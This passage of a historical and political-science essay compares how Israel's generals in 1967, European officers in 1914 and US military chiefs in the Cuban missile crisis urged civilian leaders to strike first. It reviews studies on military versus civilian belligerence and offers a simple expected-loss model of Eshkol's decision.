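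The Americans also expected Israel to win within days. History News Network reports that American analysts thought Israel could hold any three fronts while mounting a major offensive on the fourth. It also quotes Nicholas Katzenbach, then undersecretary of state, who recalled that the intelligence was "absolutely flat" in predicting that Israel could beat the Arabs "in no time at all".

Wheeler told Eban that Israel would win even if Egypt attacked Israeli airfields first. General Geva, an Israeli officer at the meeting, agreed but later told Pentagon officials that Israel would suffer heavily. American and Israeli officers therefore agreed that Israel would win but disagreed about whether Egypt would attack. The Israelis also worried more about the harm from an Egyptian first strike, because their own people would suffer it.

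On 27 May, officials at the defense ministry in Tel Aviv told the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, that a "surprise aerial attack" was "expected any moment". In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1967), he described them as emotional and evidently sincere. They said they had intercepted Egyptian messages, and that an air strike on Israel's airfields would leave the country unable to respond effectively. Barbour answered that American analysts thought otherwise. He concluded, "Clearly, Israeli military pressing very hard for authority to take preemptive action".

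The director-general of the foreign ministry asked Barbour to have an American officer sent secretly to compare estimates with the Israeli army, in the hope of calming the army down. This is good evidence that the fear was real, because a government that had invented the threat would be unlikely to ask for an expert who might expose it.

### Operation Dawn

Egypt may have been preparing to attack. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded its armed forces, planned a first strike for 27 May. Historians usually call the plan Operation Dawn. In its fullest version, Egyptian aircraft would bomb Israel's airfields, ports, cities and the Dimona reactor. Tanks would then drive from northern Sinai across the Negev desert and cut Israel in two. Oren calls the plan Asad in his article and describes a more limited attack on Eilat and other strategic targets in the Negev.

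Oren writes that the leadership in Cairo had authorized the attack and that Eban's warning stopped it. Johnson passed the warning to Moscow, and at three in the morning on 27 May the Soviet ambassador, Dmitri Pozhdaev, visited Nasser to say that the Soviet Union strongly objected to Egypt's starting a war. Nasser promptly canceled the attack. In other accounts he never approved it. The historian Avi Shlaim argues that Nasser had ruled out striking first because he expected it to give the United States a pretext to join the war, turn opinion abroad against Egypt and perhaps cost him Soviet support.

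In both versions, Nasser's commander wanted to strike first and Nasser refused, as Eshkol refused his generals the next day. Nasser was hardly a civilian by background, since he had been an army officer before he took power. But he had to deal with the diplomatic consequences of a first strike, and in both versions he refused because of them.

The evidence for Operation Dawn is weak. Arab governments have kept their archives closed, so historians have no Egyptian orders to check. The legal scholar John Quigley doubts that Egypt had any plan it would have carried out. Kurtulus knew of only one account, Oren's, that reported an Egyptian decision to attack. He sides with the historian Roland Popp, who objects that the story conflicts with earlier research and with the recollections of some people who were there. Amer probably drew up some kind of plan, but it is much less certain that Egypt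 was hours from carrying it out.

It is also unclear what Israel knew about the plan. The message about fighters and bombers fits preparations for an air attack, but Rabin and Weizman seem to have inferred the target themselves. If Oren is right, the Israelis were correct to expect an attack on 26 May, and the Americans, who saw no sign of one, were wrong. But he also says that Nasser canceled the plan on 27 May, so it is not evidence that Egypt was about to attack when Israel struck on 5 June.

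### The argument in early June

No attack came on the night of 26 May or in the following week, and by the time the generals met the ministers on 2 June, their argument had shifted mostly to the harm that delay would do.

The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), written the next day, described a rapidly growing belief in Israel that time was running out. The Israeli military was reportedly still confident of victory but increasingly nervous about its cost. The analysts thought the Israelis worried even more that Egypt might somehow get in a first air strike. The Israelis therefore still feared an Egyptian strike, as they had in late May, but they now spoke of it as something that might happen if they waited, not as something due that night.

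In the cabinet's secret resolution of 4 June, which Dayan drafted and Kurtulus quotes, the government found that the armies of Egypt, Syria and Jordan were "deployed for a multi-front attack that threatens Israel's existence". It decided to strike to free Israel from encirclement and prevent an assault. The wording describes a preemptive strike, but the ministers did not claim to know that the Arab armies had orders to attack or when they might do so.

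### What the Israelis said afterward

Critics of the war have long quoted later statements by several of the men involved. Rabin, who had just left the army, told the French newspaper Le Monde at the end of February 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. He said both sides knew that the two divisions Nasser sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive. He was describing the start of the crisis, when Israeli intelligence had also interpreted the deployment as a show of force. His remark is not evidence of what he feared on 26 May, by which time Egypt had sent far more troops.

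Matti Peled, the quartermaster general in 1967, made a broader claim in 1972, during a public argument among retired generals. He said the story that Israel had fought for its physical survival was a bluff invented after the war. Weizman agreed that year that Israel had been in no danger of destruction, but he still defended the attack as necessary for the kind of country Israel wanted to be. Both men were talking about whether Egypt could destroy Israel, not whether it was about to attack. Peled's view was consistent with what he had told ministers on 2 June 1967, that the Egyptians needed another year and a half to prepare, but Weizman had been the most alarmed of the commanders that May.

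The best-known statement on this question comes from a speech that Menachem Begin gave as prime minister to Israel's National Defense College on 8 August 1982. *Excerpts from Begin Speech at National* (2018) reproduces the passage. Begin said that in June 1967 "we again had a choice" and that the Egyptian troop concentrations in Sinai "do not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us". He added, "We must be honest with ourselves. We decided to attack him." People who quote these lines often leave out his next remark, that this was "a war of self-defense in the noblest sense of the term".

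Begin was defending his invasion of Lebanon, which many Israelis criticized as an unnecessary war, so he had a reason to argue that Israel had chosen to fight before and had been right to do so. But he was also a well-placed witness. He had sat on the parliamentary committee that heard Yariv call an Egyptian attack unlikely, and he was in the cabinet that voted for war. His account fits the evidence for early June better than the alarm of 25–27 May, which Gluska traced in the documents.

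Oren answers a different charge, that Israel wanted the war or even provoked it. He finds evidence in the Israeli archives that Israel tried to avoid war. The government sent Nasser assurances through the Americans and invited Soviet representatives to check that Israel was not massing troops near Syria. The Mossad tried to reopen a secret channel to a senior Egyptian air force officer. On 18 May Eshkol promised the United States, Britain and France that Israel would not act unless Egypt closed the straits.

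Oren makes a strong case that the government did not seek a war. But the efforts to avoid one were mostly the work of Eshkol and the diplomats, and they don't show that anyone expected an Egyptian attack on 5 June. Oren writes that by 23 May the military establishment was certain that war was inevitable, while most of the government was not. An officer who thinks war is inevitable but not imminent has a reason to choose the best moment for it, which is preventive reasoning. Karsh (2017), in *The Six-Day War*, also argues that the war was inevitable, because the Arab states rejected Jewish statehood altogether. His argument supports Israel's claim that it faced a lasting threat, but it does not make the attack preemptive.

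### Preemptive, preventive or both?

Whether the attack is classified as preemptive or preventive matters beyond this war. According to New Politics' *Looking Back June 1967 Middle East War*, many analysts regard June 1967 as the strongest case of justified preemptive self-defense, and perhaps the only one. Most international lawyers consider preventive war illegal, so the Israeli government had good reason to describe its attack as preemptive.

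Kurtulus accepts that the two sides were roughly equal in strength and on high alert. He denies that the crisis was still acute in early June or that Israel's aircraft were vulnerable. Egypt had practically stopped sending troops into Sinai, and its Fourth Armored Division had taken up defensive positions. An Egyptian vice president was due in Washington for talks on 7 June. Israel had begun building underground concrete shelters for its fighter aircraft after the 1956 war. Egypt had apparently built none, and it lost 304 of its 419 warplanes in the opening strikes.

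Kurtulus's point about the shelters is weaker than the rest, because he assumes that Israel had finished them. After the recent flights over Dimona, the Israelis also knew that they could not always stop Egyptian aircraft. More importantly, Kurtulus defines preemption largely by material conditions, while the question here is what the commanders believed. Officers can sincerely try to preempt an attack that is not coming, and Kurtulus would call the result an unintentional war.

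He has better evidence from Israel's decisions. In late May the government had the army prepare to seize the Gaza Strip so that Israel could trade it for the reopening of the straits. A government that expected a full-scale invasion within hours would hardly have planned such a limited operation. Yariv, Dayan and Sharon also worried that Israel would lose its power to deter, a danger for the coming years.

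The answer depends on the date and the person. An Israeli attack on 26 May, which Weizman wanted, would have been preemptive for him and probably for Eshkol, even if the intelligence was mistaken. For most of the generals who spoke on 2 June, an attack was preventive, because they argued that delay would benefit Egypt. Eban dropped his opposition to attacking, but not because of any new evidence that an Egyptian attack was imminent. Many Israelis would have rejected both labels, since they thought Egypt had already begun the war by closing the straits.

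The attack on 5 June was mainly preventive, but Israel's generals feared what would happen in the next few weeks, while Conrad and Moltke before 1914 had been looking years ahead. The Israeli generals also still worried that Egypt might strike their airfields first, which gave the decision a preemptive element that Conrad's proposals never had.

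## Are professional soldiers more inclined than civilians to strike first?

Conrad, Moltke and most of the Israeli generals wanted to fight before the odds got worse. But historians study July 1914 and June 1967 because those crises ended in war, and crises in which officers urged restraint and no war followed attract less attention. Political scientists have compared many governments, leaders and decisions to find out whether soldiers in general lean toward striking first.

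Studies reach different answers depending on which soldiers they examine. Governments run by officers start more conflicts than governments run by civilians. In the United States, officers advising civilian leaders have seldom been more eager than those leaders to start a fight, though they have usually wanted to use more force once it began. There is much less evidence on what officers advise in a crisis when they think time is running out.

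### Why armies might prefer to attack

Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that officers want war because armies grow in wartime, which creates more promotions. In 1919 the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that professional armies need wars to justify their existence. In *Militarism* (2001), Van Evera finds no evidence that armies benefit from war or believe they do. He cites a Tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies" and American naval officers who thought the Civil War had "ruined the navy."

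Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), and Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), looked instead at what armies gain from planning to attack. An attacker chooses the time and place, so its staff can plan and rehearse the opening moves, while a defender has to prepare for whatever the enemy might do. Attacking also takes more troops and equipment, which helps justify a larger budget. Attack plans are fast and complicated, so ministers find them hard to check or change, and officers have more freedom as a result. Moltke's plan offered the German general staff all of these advantages.

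*How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) distinguishes wanting offensive plans from wanting to start wars. An army with offensive plans may intend to use them only if war comes. But such plans can still create pressure to strike first. If a plan depends on moving before the enemy is ready, even an officer who would prefer peace has to warn the government against waiting.

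Van Evera thinks armies cause wars mostly as a side effect of promoting themselves. They want governments to fund military forces but do not especially want them to use those forces. To win that funding, officers exaggerate how hostile other states are, how easy conquest is and how much a state gains by moving first. They also exaggerate "windows", periods in which a state has an advantage it will soon lose. A minister who believes these claims has reasons for war that the officers may never have intended to give him. Officers can also come to believe their own arguments, which Van Evera calls "blowback".

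In *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994), Scott Sagan argued that officers are more likely than civilians to expect an eventual war with a given rival, because of who chooses a military career and how they are trained. An officer who expects this has a reason to favor preventive war against a rival that is growing stronger, and to see diplomacy as a delay that helps the enemy. Sagan added that officers plan the campaign in more detail than the peace that follows. Eshkol made a similar complaint in 1967, when he reminded his generals that the Arabs would still be there after a victory.

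### The cautious professional

Samuel Huntington came to the opposite conclusion in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). In his account, the professional officer sees threats everywhere and always wants a stronger army, but is reluctant to use it. He wrote that "the military man rarely favors war." Horowitz and Stam list several reasons for such caution: soldiers are the ones who will die, a defeat can end a general's career, and officers often think that civilians underestimate the losses and risks of fighting. The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued in 1960 that people think of professional armies as warlike because they know little about them.

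Huntington included the German generals before 1914 among his cautious professionals, which is hard to accept given how often Moltke called for a preventive war. Huntington's own claim that officers judge other states by their capabilities rather than their intentions may explain the mistake. An officer who thinks this way will usually respond to a threat by asking for more weapons. But if he believes the rival is arming faster than his own country can, as Moltke did about Russia, the same habit can lead him to recommend war now, whatever the rival intends. So Huntington and Sagan may be describing the same kind of officer in different circumstances.

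The best evidence for military caution comes from the United States. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crisis*, first published in 1977, Betts (1991) examined twenty American decisions about intervening abroad and ten about escalating, including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. He found that the service chiefs were seldom more eager to intervene than the president's civilian advisers. The chiefs often disagreed among themselves, and presidents were more likely to follow their advice when it was against intervening. But once American forces were committed, the generals usually wanted to use more force, and sooner, than the civilians did. These attitudes are compatible, because an officer who dislikes small, gradual operations may oppose intervening and then, if overruled, ask for everything he thinks he needs to win.

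*Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989) covers American decisions after 1973 and reports much the same pattern. The military was "neither the most bellicose nor the most commanding" voice advising the president, though senior officers were not doves and did have influence. These officers had recently lost the Vietnam War, so they had unusually good reason to be careful. Both studies also cover only the United States, where presidents could dismiss generals, as Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur in 1951.

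Van Evera counted cases from other countries and found armies somewhat more hawkish than civilians overall. He calls the count "back-of-the-envelope" because nobody had surveyed military advice worldwide. The Israeli army pressed its government for war in 1956 and 1967, and the Egyptian and Jordanian armies did the same in 1967. But German generals were more cautious than Hitler in the 1930s, and Marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim tried to keep Finland out of war in 1939. General Pietro Badoglio advised Mussolini against entering the Second World War, and the Soviet high command opposed the invasion of Afghanistan.

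Van Evera then set aside Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and several other states before 1914, along with Japan before 1941, because officers there may have absorbed their own propaganda. Without these cases, the difference between soldiers and civilians disappears. Excluding them may be fair if the question is whether soldiers are naturally warlike. But a chancellor whose generals are urging war faces the same pressure wherever their preference came from, so these cases should be counted when predicting what advice a government will get. With them included, soldiers look more inclined to attack than civilians.

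### When officers run the government

*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) was the first statistical test of the idea that officers are more cautious than civilians. Sechser suspected that the caution Huntington saw in officers came from civilian control. Officers might have good reasons to favor force but keep quiet where civilians can punish them for a failed military action. If so, armies that civilians don't control should be more aggressive.

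Sechser compared how often different kinds of states started military action against others. States with strong civilian control did so less often on average than states without it. Sechser also found that states under military rule were more likely to start conflicts than states under civilian rule. This second difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, though it could still be small.

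Argentina is the usual example of a military government that struck first. General Leopoldo Galtieri took over the ruling junta in December 1981, and less than four months later Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Britain retook them in June 1982.

Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), classified dictatorships by whether the ruling group was military or civilian and whether its other members could hold the leader to account. She compared how often each type started militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999. Civilian dictatorships with an accountable leader, such as those run by a strong party, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Juntas were more belligerent, even though the officers around a junta's leader could remove him. Weeks argued that these officers did not hold him back because they were less skeptical about force than civilians.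 Dictators whom nobody could remove also started more disputes, whether or not they came from the army.

Military governments may start more conflicts partly because they have more dangerous neighbors. Armies are more likely to take and keep power in states whose territory is under threat, and such states would have more disputes under any government. In one comparison of autocracies, the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappeared after controlling for territorial threats. In other comparisons, at least some military rulers still turned to force unusually soon after taking office. The evidence on military rule is therefore weaker than Sechser's result alone suggests.

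Many governments fall between a junta and full civilian control. In *Generals in the Cabinet*, White (2021) counted the posts that serving officers held in cabinets and state councils around the world, and tested three explanations of how their presence affects the risk of starting a conflict. The first is that officers push the government toward force. The second is that they restrain it because they know the losses that fighting brings. The third is that soldiers and civilians who share power compete for influence and so make worse decisions together. White found the most support for the third.

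White's result fits what happened in Berlin in 1914, when the chancellor and the chief of the general staff sent Vienna contradictory advice on the same day. It also suggests that a few officers in a civilian government could make war more likely even if they were no more warlike than their colleagues.

The number of officers in a government does not always predict whether it will strike first. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Conflict, Generations, and Long-term Change in Civil-Military Relations* (2017), officers dominated the Egyptian cabinet in 1967 but had mostly withdrawn to defense posts by 1973, with the consent of many senior commanders. Yet Egypt's president, a former officer, declined to strike first in 1967, and Egypt started the war of October 1973.

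*How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* argues that civilian control can make force easier to use, because the public may regard the army's operations as more legitimate when elected leaders are clearly in charge. This effect requires a political culture that already accepts military solutions and an outside event to trigger it. The argument does not contradict Sechser's averages, but it means that stronger civilian control will not always reduce the chance of an attack.

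### Leaders who once served

Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, studied how the share of veterans in the executive branch and Congress related to American disputes with other states from 1816 to 1992. When that share was higher, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force in those it did start. Betts had found much the same among serving officers, and Gelpi and Feaver note that veterans' views on force are closer to those of officers than to those of other civilians.

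Their 2004 book, *Choosing Your Battles*, reports that officers and veterans were more doubtful than civilians who had never served about using force for purposes such as protecting human rights abroad, but not about confronting a powerful rival. According to Horowitz and Stam, the survey behind the book showed that people with military experience tended to see China as a greater threat. American officers' reluctance to intervene in small wars may therefore be a poor guide to how they would view a preventive attack on a great power.

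Horowitz and Stam studied more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004, separating leaders who had fought from those who had only served. Former rebels and leaders with military service but no combat were the most likely to start militarized disputes and wars. Leaders who had seen combat were no more likely than others to start conflicts, except where civilian control of the army was weak. Horowitz and Stam suggest that service without combat makes a leader comfortable with armies without teaching him what can go wrong. To check whether dangerous countries simply choose more military men as leaders, they looked at leaders who took office in ways that were close to random, and the pattern held.

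Kaiser Wilhelm II has been cited as an example of a leader who had served but never fought. He fits the pattern only partly, because he made late attempts to limit the war in 1914.

Gelpi and Feaver measured the share of veterans across the government of one democracy, while Horowitz and Stam compared individual rulers in every kind of state, so their results may be compatible even though many American veterans never saw combat. Whether military service shapes politicians' behavior is still debated. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025), a study of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, calls it a central puzzle.

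### Why the results can all be right

The findings of Sechser, Betts, and Gelpi and Feaver do not contradict one another, because they concern three groups that probably behave differently. Sechser's findings are about generals who rule a country. Such a general can order an attack himself, and no minister can dismiss him if it fails. Betts's are about generals who advise a president. They have to persuade someone else, and may take the blame for a defeat in a war they recommended. Gelpi and Feaver's are about presidents who once served in the military. They have the final say, but must also answer to voters, party colleagues or rivals.

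The evidence that combat makes heads of state more careful is especially hard to apply to their advisers. Conrad had served in the occupation of Bosnia, Moltke had fought in France in 1870, and most of the Israeli generals had fought in 1948. These officers still urged their governments to attack.

None of these studies measures whether an officer who believes that a window is closing is more likely than a minister in the same government to recommend striking first. Sechser, Weeks, and Horowitz and Stam counted what states did, so their figures omit advice that governments rejected. They would miss most of Conrad's proposals of 1913, and they would count Israel's attack in 1967 as the act of a civilian government, even though Israel's generals had been demanding it for almost two weeks. Many of the disputes in such data are also minor threats or shows of force in which no one was under pressure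 to act quickly.

*Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* compared survey answers from 470 active-duty American officers with those from a representative sample of the public, on topics including the proper role of military force. Such a survey can show what officers believe in general, but answering a questionnaire is very different from advising a president who has three days to decide. The best available evidence on such advice is the record of particular crises.

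### Preventive war talk in Washington, 1950–54

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The United States still had far more bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, but its lead was clearly going to shrink. Some Americans began to argue for attacking before that happened.

Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter in the summer of 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if someone gave him the order. The air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, suspended him. A few days earlier the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, a civilian who had been a lawyer and banker, had said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The White House disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post until the following year. President Truman then told the country that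 the United States did not believe in preventive war. His advisers had already considered the idea that spring and rejected it in NSC 68, a review of policy toward the Soviet Union.

The idea of preventive war came back under Dwight Eisenhower, once the United States and the Soviet Union had both begun testing hydrogen bombs. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before it could do the United States catastrophic harm. The army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. Eisenhower, who had spent most of his life in the army, had himself wondered in a private memorandum in September 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment.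 By the beginning of 1955 his government's formal policy ruled out preventive war.

Sagan uses these years as evidence for his theory, and officers did reason as he predicts, especially in the air force. But a civilian secretary made the most prominent public call for preventive war, and General Ridgway made one of the strongest objections to it. His service, the army, would have had a smaller role than the air force in a war that bombers were supposed to win, so the split partly followed the services' interests. The advocates had years to make their case, and neither president had to answer them by a fixed date.

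### The Joint Chiefs and Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers expected some of the missiles to be ready to fire within days or weeks, which gave him a deadline of sorts. Attacking them would have been mainly preventive, since few people in Washington thought the Soviet Union was about to launch them.

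Soldiers and civilians largely agreed at first in the Cuban missile crisis. On the first day, Kennedy expected to bomb at least the missile sites, while the Joint Chiefs wanted a much larger air attack. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, reported that they would rather do nothing than strike only the missiles, because a limited strike would give up surprise and leave Cuban aircraft free to retaliate.

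Over the following days Kennedy and most of his civilian advisers, but not the chiefs, moved toward a naval blockade, which would stop further deliveries and give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. When Kennedy met the chiefs on 19 October, he worried that the Soviet Union would answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin. General Curtis LeMay of the air force replied that the Soviets would do nothing if the United States acted firmly. He argued that a blockade would lead to war anyway, on worse terms, because the Soviets would use the time to hide the missiles and prepare. He compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

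Some civilians agreed with the chiefs. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued hard for bombing the missile sites. Kennedy also got useful military advice against an attack. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the strike, told him that even a large one could not be sure of destroying every missile. No civilian could have supplied this professional estimate, and it weakened the case for acting quickly because a surviving missile might be fired at an American city.

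The blockade began on 24 October. Two days later, in a letter that Horowitz and Stam quote at the start of their paper, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he had "participated in two wars" and knew how destructive war was. On 27 October, as work on the missile sites continued, the chiefs recommended a massive air strike within two days and then an invasion. Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw the missiles. By later accounts, LeMay still wanted to attack.

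The Cuban missile crisis is closer to 1914 and 1967 than anything in the statistics, and senior officers favored striking first more consistently than civilians did during it. The two groups seem to have differed less in their first reactions than in how they responded to delay. Kennedy thought each day gave Khrushchev another chance to retreat, while the Joint Chiefs thought it made an attack harder. The chiefs also badly underestimated what an attack would involve. They did not know that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and had supplied them with nuclear warheads for use against an invasion.

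## Why did Eshkol hold out longer than the Tsar and the Kaiser?

Israel's generals first asked for an attack on 23 May 1967, and the government voted for one twelve days later. Tsar Nicholas II canceled general mobilization on the evening of 29 July 1914 and ordered it again the next afternoon. In Berlin, Falkenhayn asked for the first military measures on 29 July and the Kaiser signed the mobilization order on 1 August, though most of the resistance in between came from Bethmann Hollweg.

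The Tsar was resisting mobilization while Eshkol was resisting an attack, so their delays are not quite comparable. Eshkol refused a full call-up when the crisis began, but by about 24 May he had let the army mobilize most of its field units. He could allow this because an Israeli army at its war positions could still wait before attacking.

### Five differences

| | St Petersburg, 1914 | Berlin, 1914 | Israel, 1967 |
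|---|---|---|---|
| How fast did officers say delay would hurt? | Within days, because a partial mobilization would spoil the general one | "By the day", with no figure | By the hour on 26 May; over two or three weeks on 2 June |
| Did the plan offer more than one option? | Barely. The staff had no workable partial mobilization, but a mobilized army could wait. | No. Mobilizing meant invading Belgium. | Yes. The army could call up reserves in stages, wait, seize the Gaza Strip or attack in Sinai. |
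| Who else could assess the military claim? | Nobody the Tsar consulted | Nobody. The war minister agreed with the chief of the general staff. | American intelligence and former generals in the cabinet |
| What could waiting gain? | German mediation, until Sazonov said it had failed | A Russian mobilization to blame for the war, and perhaps British neutrality | An American convoy, and arms and sympathy after a war |
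| Were the civilians united? | Yes, for general mobilization, by 30 July | No, but Bethmann had no influential ally | No. The cabinet split nine to nine. |

The urgency of the officers' warnings explains little of why Eshkol held out longer. On 26 May he told the Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee that some commanders thought "every hour passing might be crucial", a stronger claim than Moltke's, yet he waited nine more days. It helped that his officers did not all sound equally alarmed. At the same meeting, a member asked Rabin why he had not yet called up the men needed to defend the other fronts, and Rabin answered, "I believe we still have time."

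The lack of options explains more about Berlin than about St Petersburg. Eshkol conceded mobilization and kept talking, but Bethmann could not do the same because German mobilization began with an invasion. The Tsar could have, since the Russian army could mobilize without attacking. But he knew Germany would probably mobilize in response, so the rigid German plan limited his choices too.

Bethmann and Eshkol resisted while they could name something that waiting might bring. Bethmann wanted Russia to mobilize first, and he gave way within minutes of hearing that it had. Eshkol wanted the convoy or, failing that, American understanding. Waiting also brought in weapons. Eshkol told the committee that France was sending what Israel asked for, even some airplanes. Nicholas hoped for German mediation, and his resistance ended when the Kaiser threatened to stop mediating and Sazonov told him that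 diplomacy had failed.

A firm American guarantee might have kept Eshkol waiting longer. On 3 June the CIA reported a growing belief in Israel that it must soon either strike or get "absolutely iron-clad security assurances from the West". A week earlier, in the State Department telegram about the Israeli military's pressure for an attack, Ambassador Barbour had written that the government's decision depended on what the United States would do if Israel held back and Egypt attacked. Johnson could not promise to fight without Congress's approval, so the Israelis never got a guarantee they would have accepted instead of attacking.

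Divisions among civilians slowed Israel down because each cabinet minister had one vote and a tie meant no war. The ministers were also used to refusing the army. In January 1967, the army asked to use aircraft against Syrian military targets. Shapira replied that it was "better to be on high alert than at war", according to Tablet, and he and Barzilai blocked the proposal by insisting that they had to consult their parties. In April, the cabinet hesitated over Rabin's plan to start farming about 150 acres of disputed land near the Syrian border, even though Eshkol argued passionately for it. In Berlin, Bethmann also disagreed with the generals, but there was no vote he could use to block them.

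The best-supported explanation is that Eshkol had something definite to wait for and that mobilization did not commit him to war while he waited. Three governments are too few to show how much each of the differences between them mattered.

### A simple model

The argument between Eshkol and his generals can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let D be the losses from striking today, q the chance that war comes later if Israel waits, and L the losses in that later war. If peace brings no losses, the expected losses from waiting are q × L. Striking today looks better when q × L is greater than D, or equivalently when q is greater than D ÷ L.

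The numbers below are invented. The units are arbitrary and combine lives, money and lost support.

| Who is calculating | q | L | D | q × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generals, late May | 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 48 | Strike |
| Eshkol, late May | 0.8 | 60 | 30 + 25 = 55 | 48 | Wait |
| Eshkol, a week later | 0.8 | 70 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 56 | Strike |

In late May Eshkol and the generals agree about the chance of a later war and how bad it would be. They disagree only about the 25 units that Eshkol adds to D for lost foreign support. He doesn't add them to L because other governments would blame Israel for starting a war but not for being attacked. With these numbers, the generals should strike if they think the chance of a later war is above 50 percent, while Eshkol should wait unless he thinks it is above about 92 percent. Both sides can reason correctly and still disagree, because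 only Eshkol counts the lost foreign support.

A week later Eshkol's threshold has fallen to 50 percent, mostly because of diplomacy. The drop in the foreign cost from 25 to 5 would alone have made striking better than waiting by 13 units, while the rise in L from 60 to 70 would alone have made it better by only one. This matches the order of events in 1967, when Eshkol agreed to a date for war as it became clear that Washington would probably tolerate an attack. By the cabinet meeting of 4 June he was using the generals' argument himself. When several ministers wanted to put off the decision, he pointed to the harm each day's delay would do, according to The Jewish Press.

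Some civilians made the same calculation as the generals. David Hacohen, who chaired the parliamentary committee, said on 26 May that war was inevitable and that any later war with the Arabs would cost more blood. If war is certain, q is 1, and striking today is better if L is even slightly larger than D. That conclusion depends heavily on the certainty of war. If D is 30 and L is 40, striking is better only when the chance of war is above 75 percent. Hacohen agreed with Eshkol that Israel could not attack while Eban was talking to Johnson, but he thought any further pause would endanger the country's existence.

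### When preparing for war makes it likelier

In 1914 governments were changing q, which the model treats as a fact about the world that they can only estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two hostile states each put q at 0.4, L at 60 and D at 30. The expected loss from waiting is 24, which is less than D, so both prefer to wait. Then one of them mobilizes as a precaution. The other now thinks war is likelier and raises its q to 0.6. Its expected loss from waiting rises to 36, and striking becomes the better choice, although neither government wanted war at the start.

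In his memorandum of 29 July, Moltke described how each mobilization would force the next. But he presented this as something that would happen to Germany, not as a reason for Germany to hold off mobilizing. He also assumed the worst about the Russians, writing that they were pretending to take only precautions so that they could advance within days of announcing mobilization. Russian officers could have said much the same about Austria-Hungary and Germany.

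Rabin was more alert to this danger in 1967. He told the parliamentary committee that he had at first quietly called up only about 16,000 men, because a larger call-up might frighten the other side and make matters worse if Egypt was only making a show of force. Yariv conceded at the same meeting that the later, much larger mobilization did alarm Nasser. Israel's staged call-up slowed the escalation for about a week but did not stop it.

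The model also assumes that a strike ends the conflict. Eshkol doubted this and said Israel might have to fight every ten years. If he was right, D should include some of the harm from the next war, and an ally who would resupply Israel was worth more than the generals thought. L also doesn't have to rise with time. It could have fallen while Israel waited if the army trained and bought weapons faster than Egypt dug in.

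### Who supplies the numbers

Officers in all three countries urged action, and they also supplied most of the evidence about the harm delay would do. A minister can form his own view of foreign support, and his diplomats can tell him something about q. But L depends on troop movements, ammunition stocks and the readiness of aircraft, which he learns about mainly from the general staff. The staff can therefore influence the decision without lying and without having any power to make it.

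On 2 June Gavish, the southern commander, showed the ministers where Egypt's forces had been on 22 May, where they had been a week earlier and where they were that morning. More were on their way from Yemen. His maps may have been accurate, but ministers could not judge from Egypt's growing strength alone whether Israel's position was getting worse, since the Israeli army had been growing too. Hod, the air force commander, said his pilots would do their job under any conditions but that each 24 hours of delay increased the losses they might suffer, an increase ministers had no way to estimate for themselves.

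In Israel, the estimate of the chance of war also came largely from the military. Yariv, who judged Nasser's intentions, was an army officer on the general staff. Moltke similarly cited "current intelligence" that France seemed to be preparing for mobilization. When the same institution estimates q and L and also recommends a strike, its errors or biases can affect every part of the calculation except the diplomatic damage.

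At the parliamentary committee on 26 May, Yosef Serlin said he could not take a political position without knowing the military one. Peres thought the government was entitled to keep its plans secret, but would then have to decide alone, without claiming the opposition's agreement. Barzilai, the health minister, had gone further in April, after a clash over border farming in which Israel shot down six Syrian aircraft. He told his colleagues that someone seemed to have preempted their decision and that, if so, this was a serious lapse.

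Eshkol tried to test what the generals told him. After the second flight over Dimona, he asked why six Israeli aircraft were not circling the reactor day and night. According to the Wilson Center's minutes, the generals said this would wear the aircraft out, and he had no obvious way to challenge the answer. He also told the ministers that Weizman was more temperamental than Rabin, perhaps to discount Weizman's warning, which was the more frightening of the two.

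The Americans gave Eshkol a better check on the Israeli estimates. They put Egypt's force in Sinai at about 50,000 men, half the Israeli figure, and thought its positions were defensive, according to History News Network. The CIA called the Israeli estimates "a political gambit" meant to win American support and weapons. Washington was not neutral, since it wanted Israel to wait and would not suffer if its analysts were wrong. But Eshkol learned from the disagreement that informed people could look at much the same evidence and see no attack coming.

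Bethmann had nobody to give him a second opinion in 1914. General von Staabs did not publish his challenge to Moltke's claim about the railways until 1925.

### Was Israel simply stronger?

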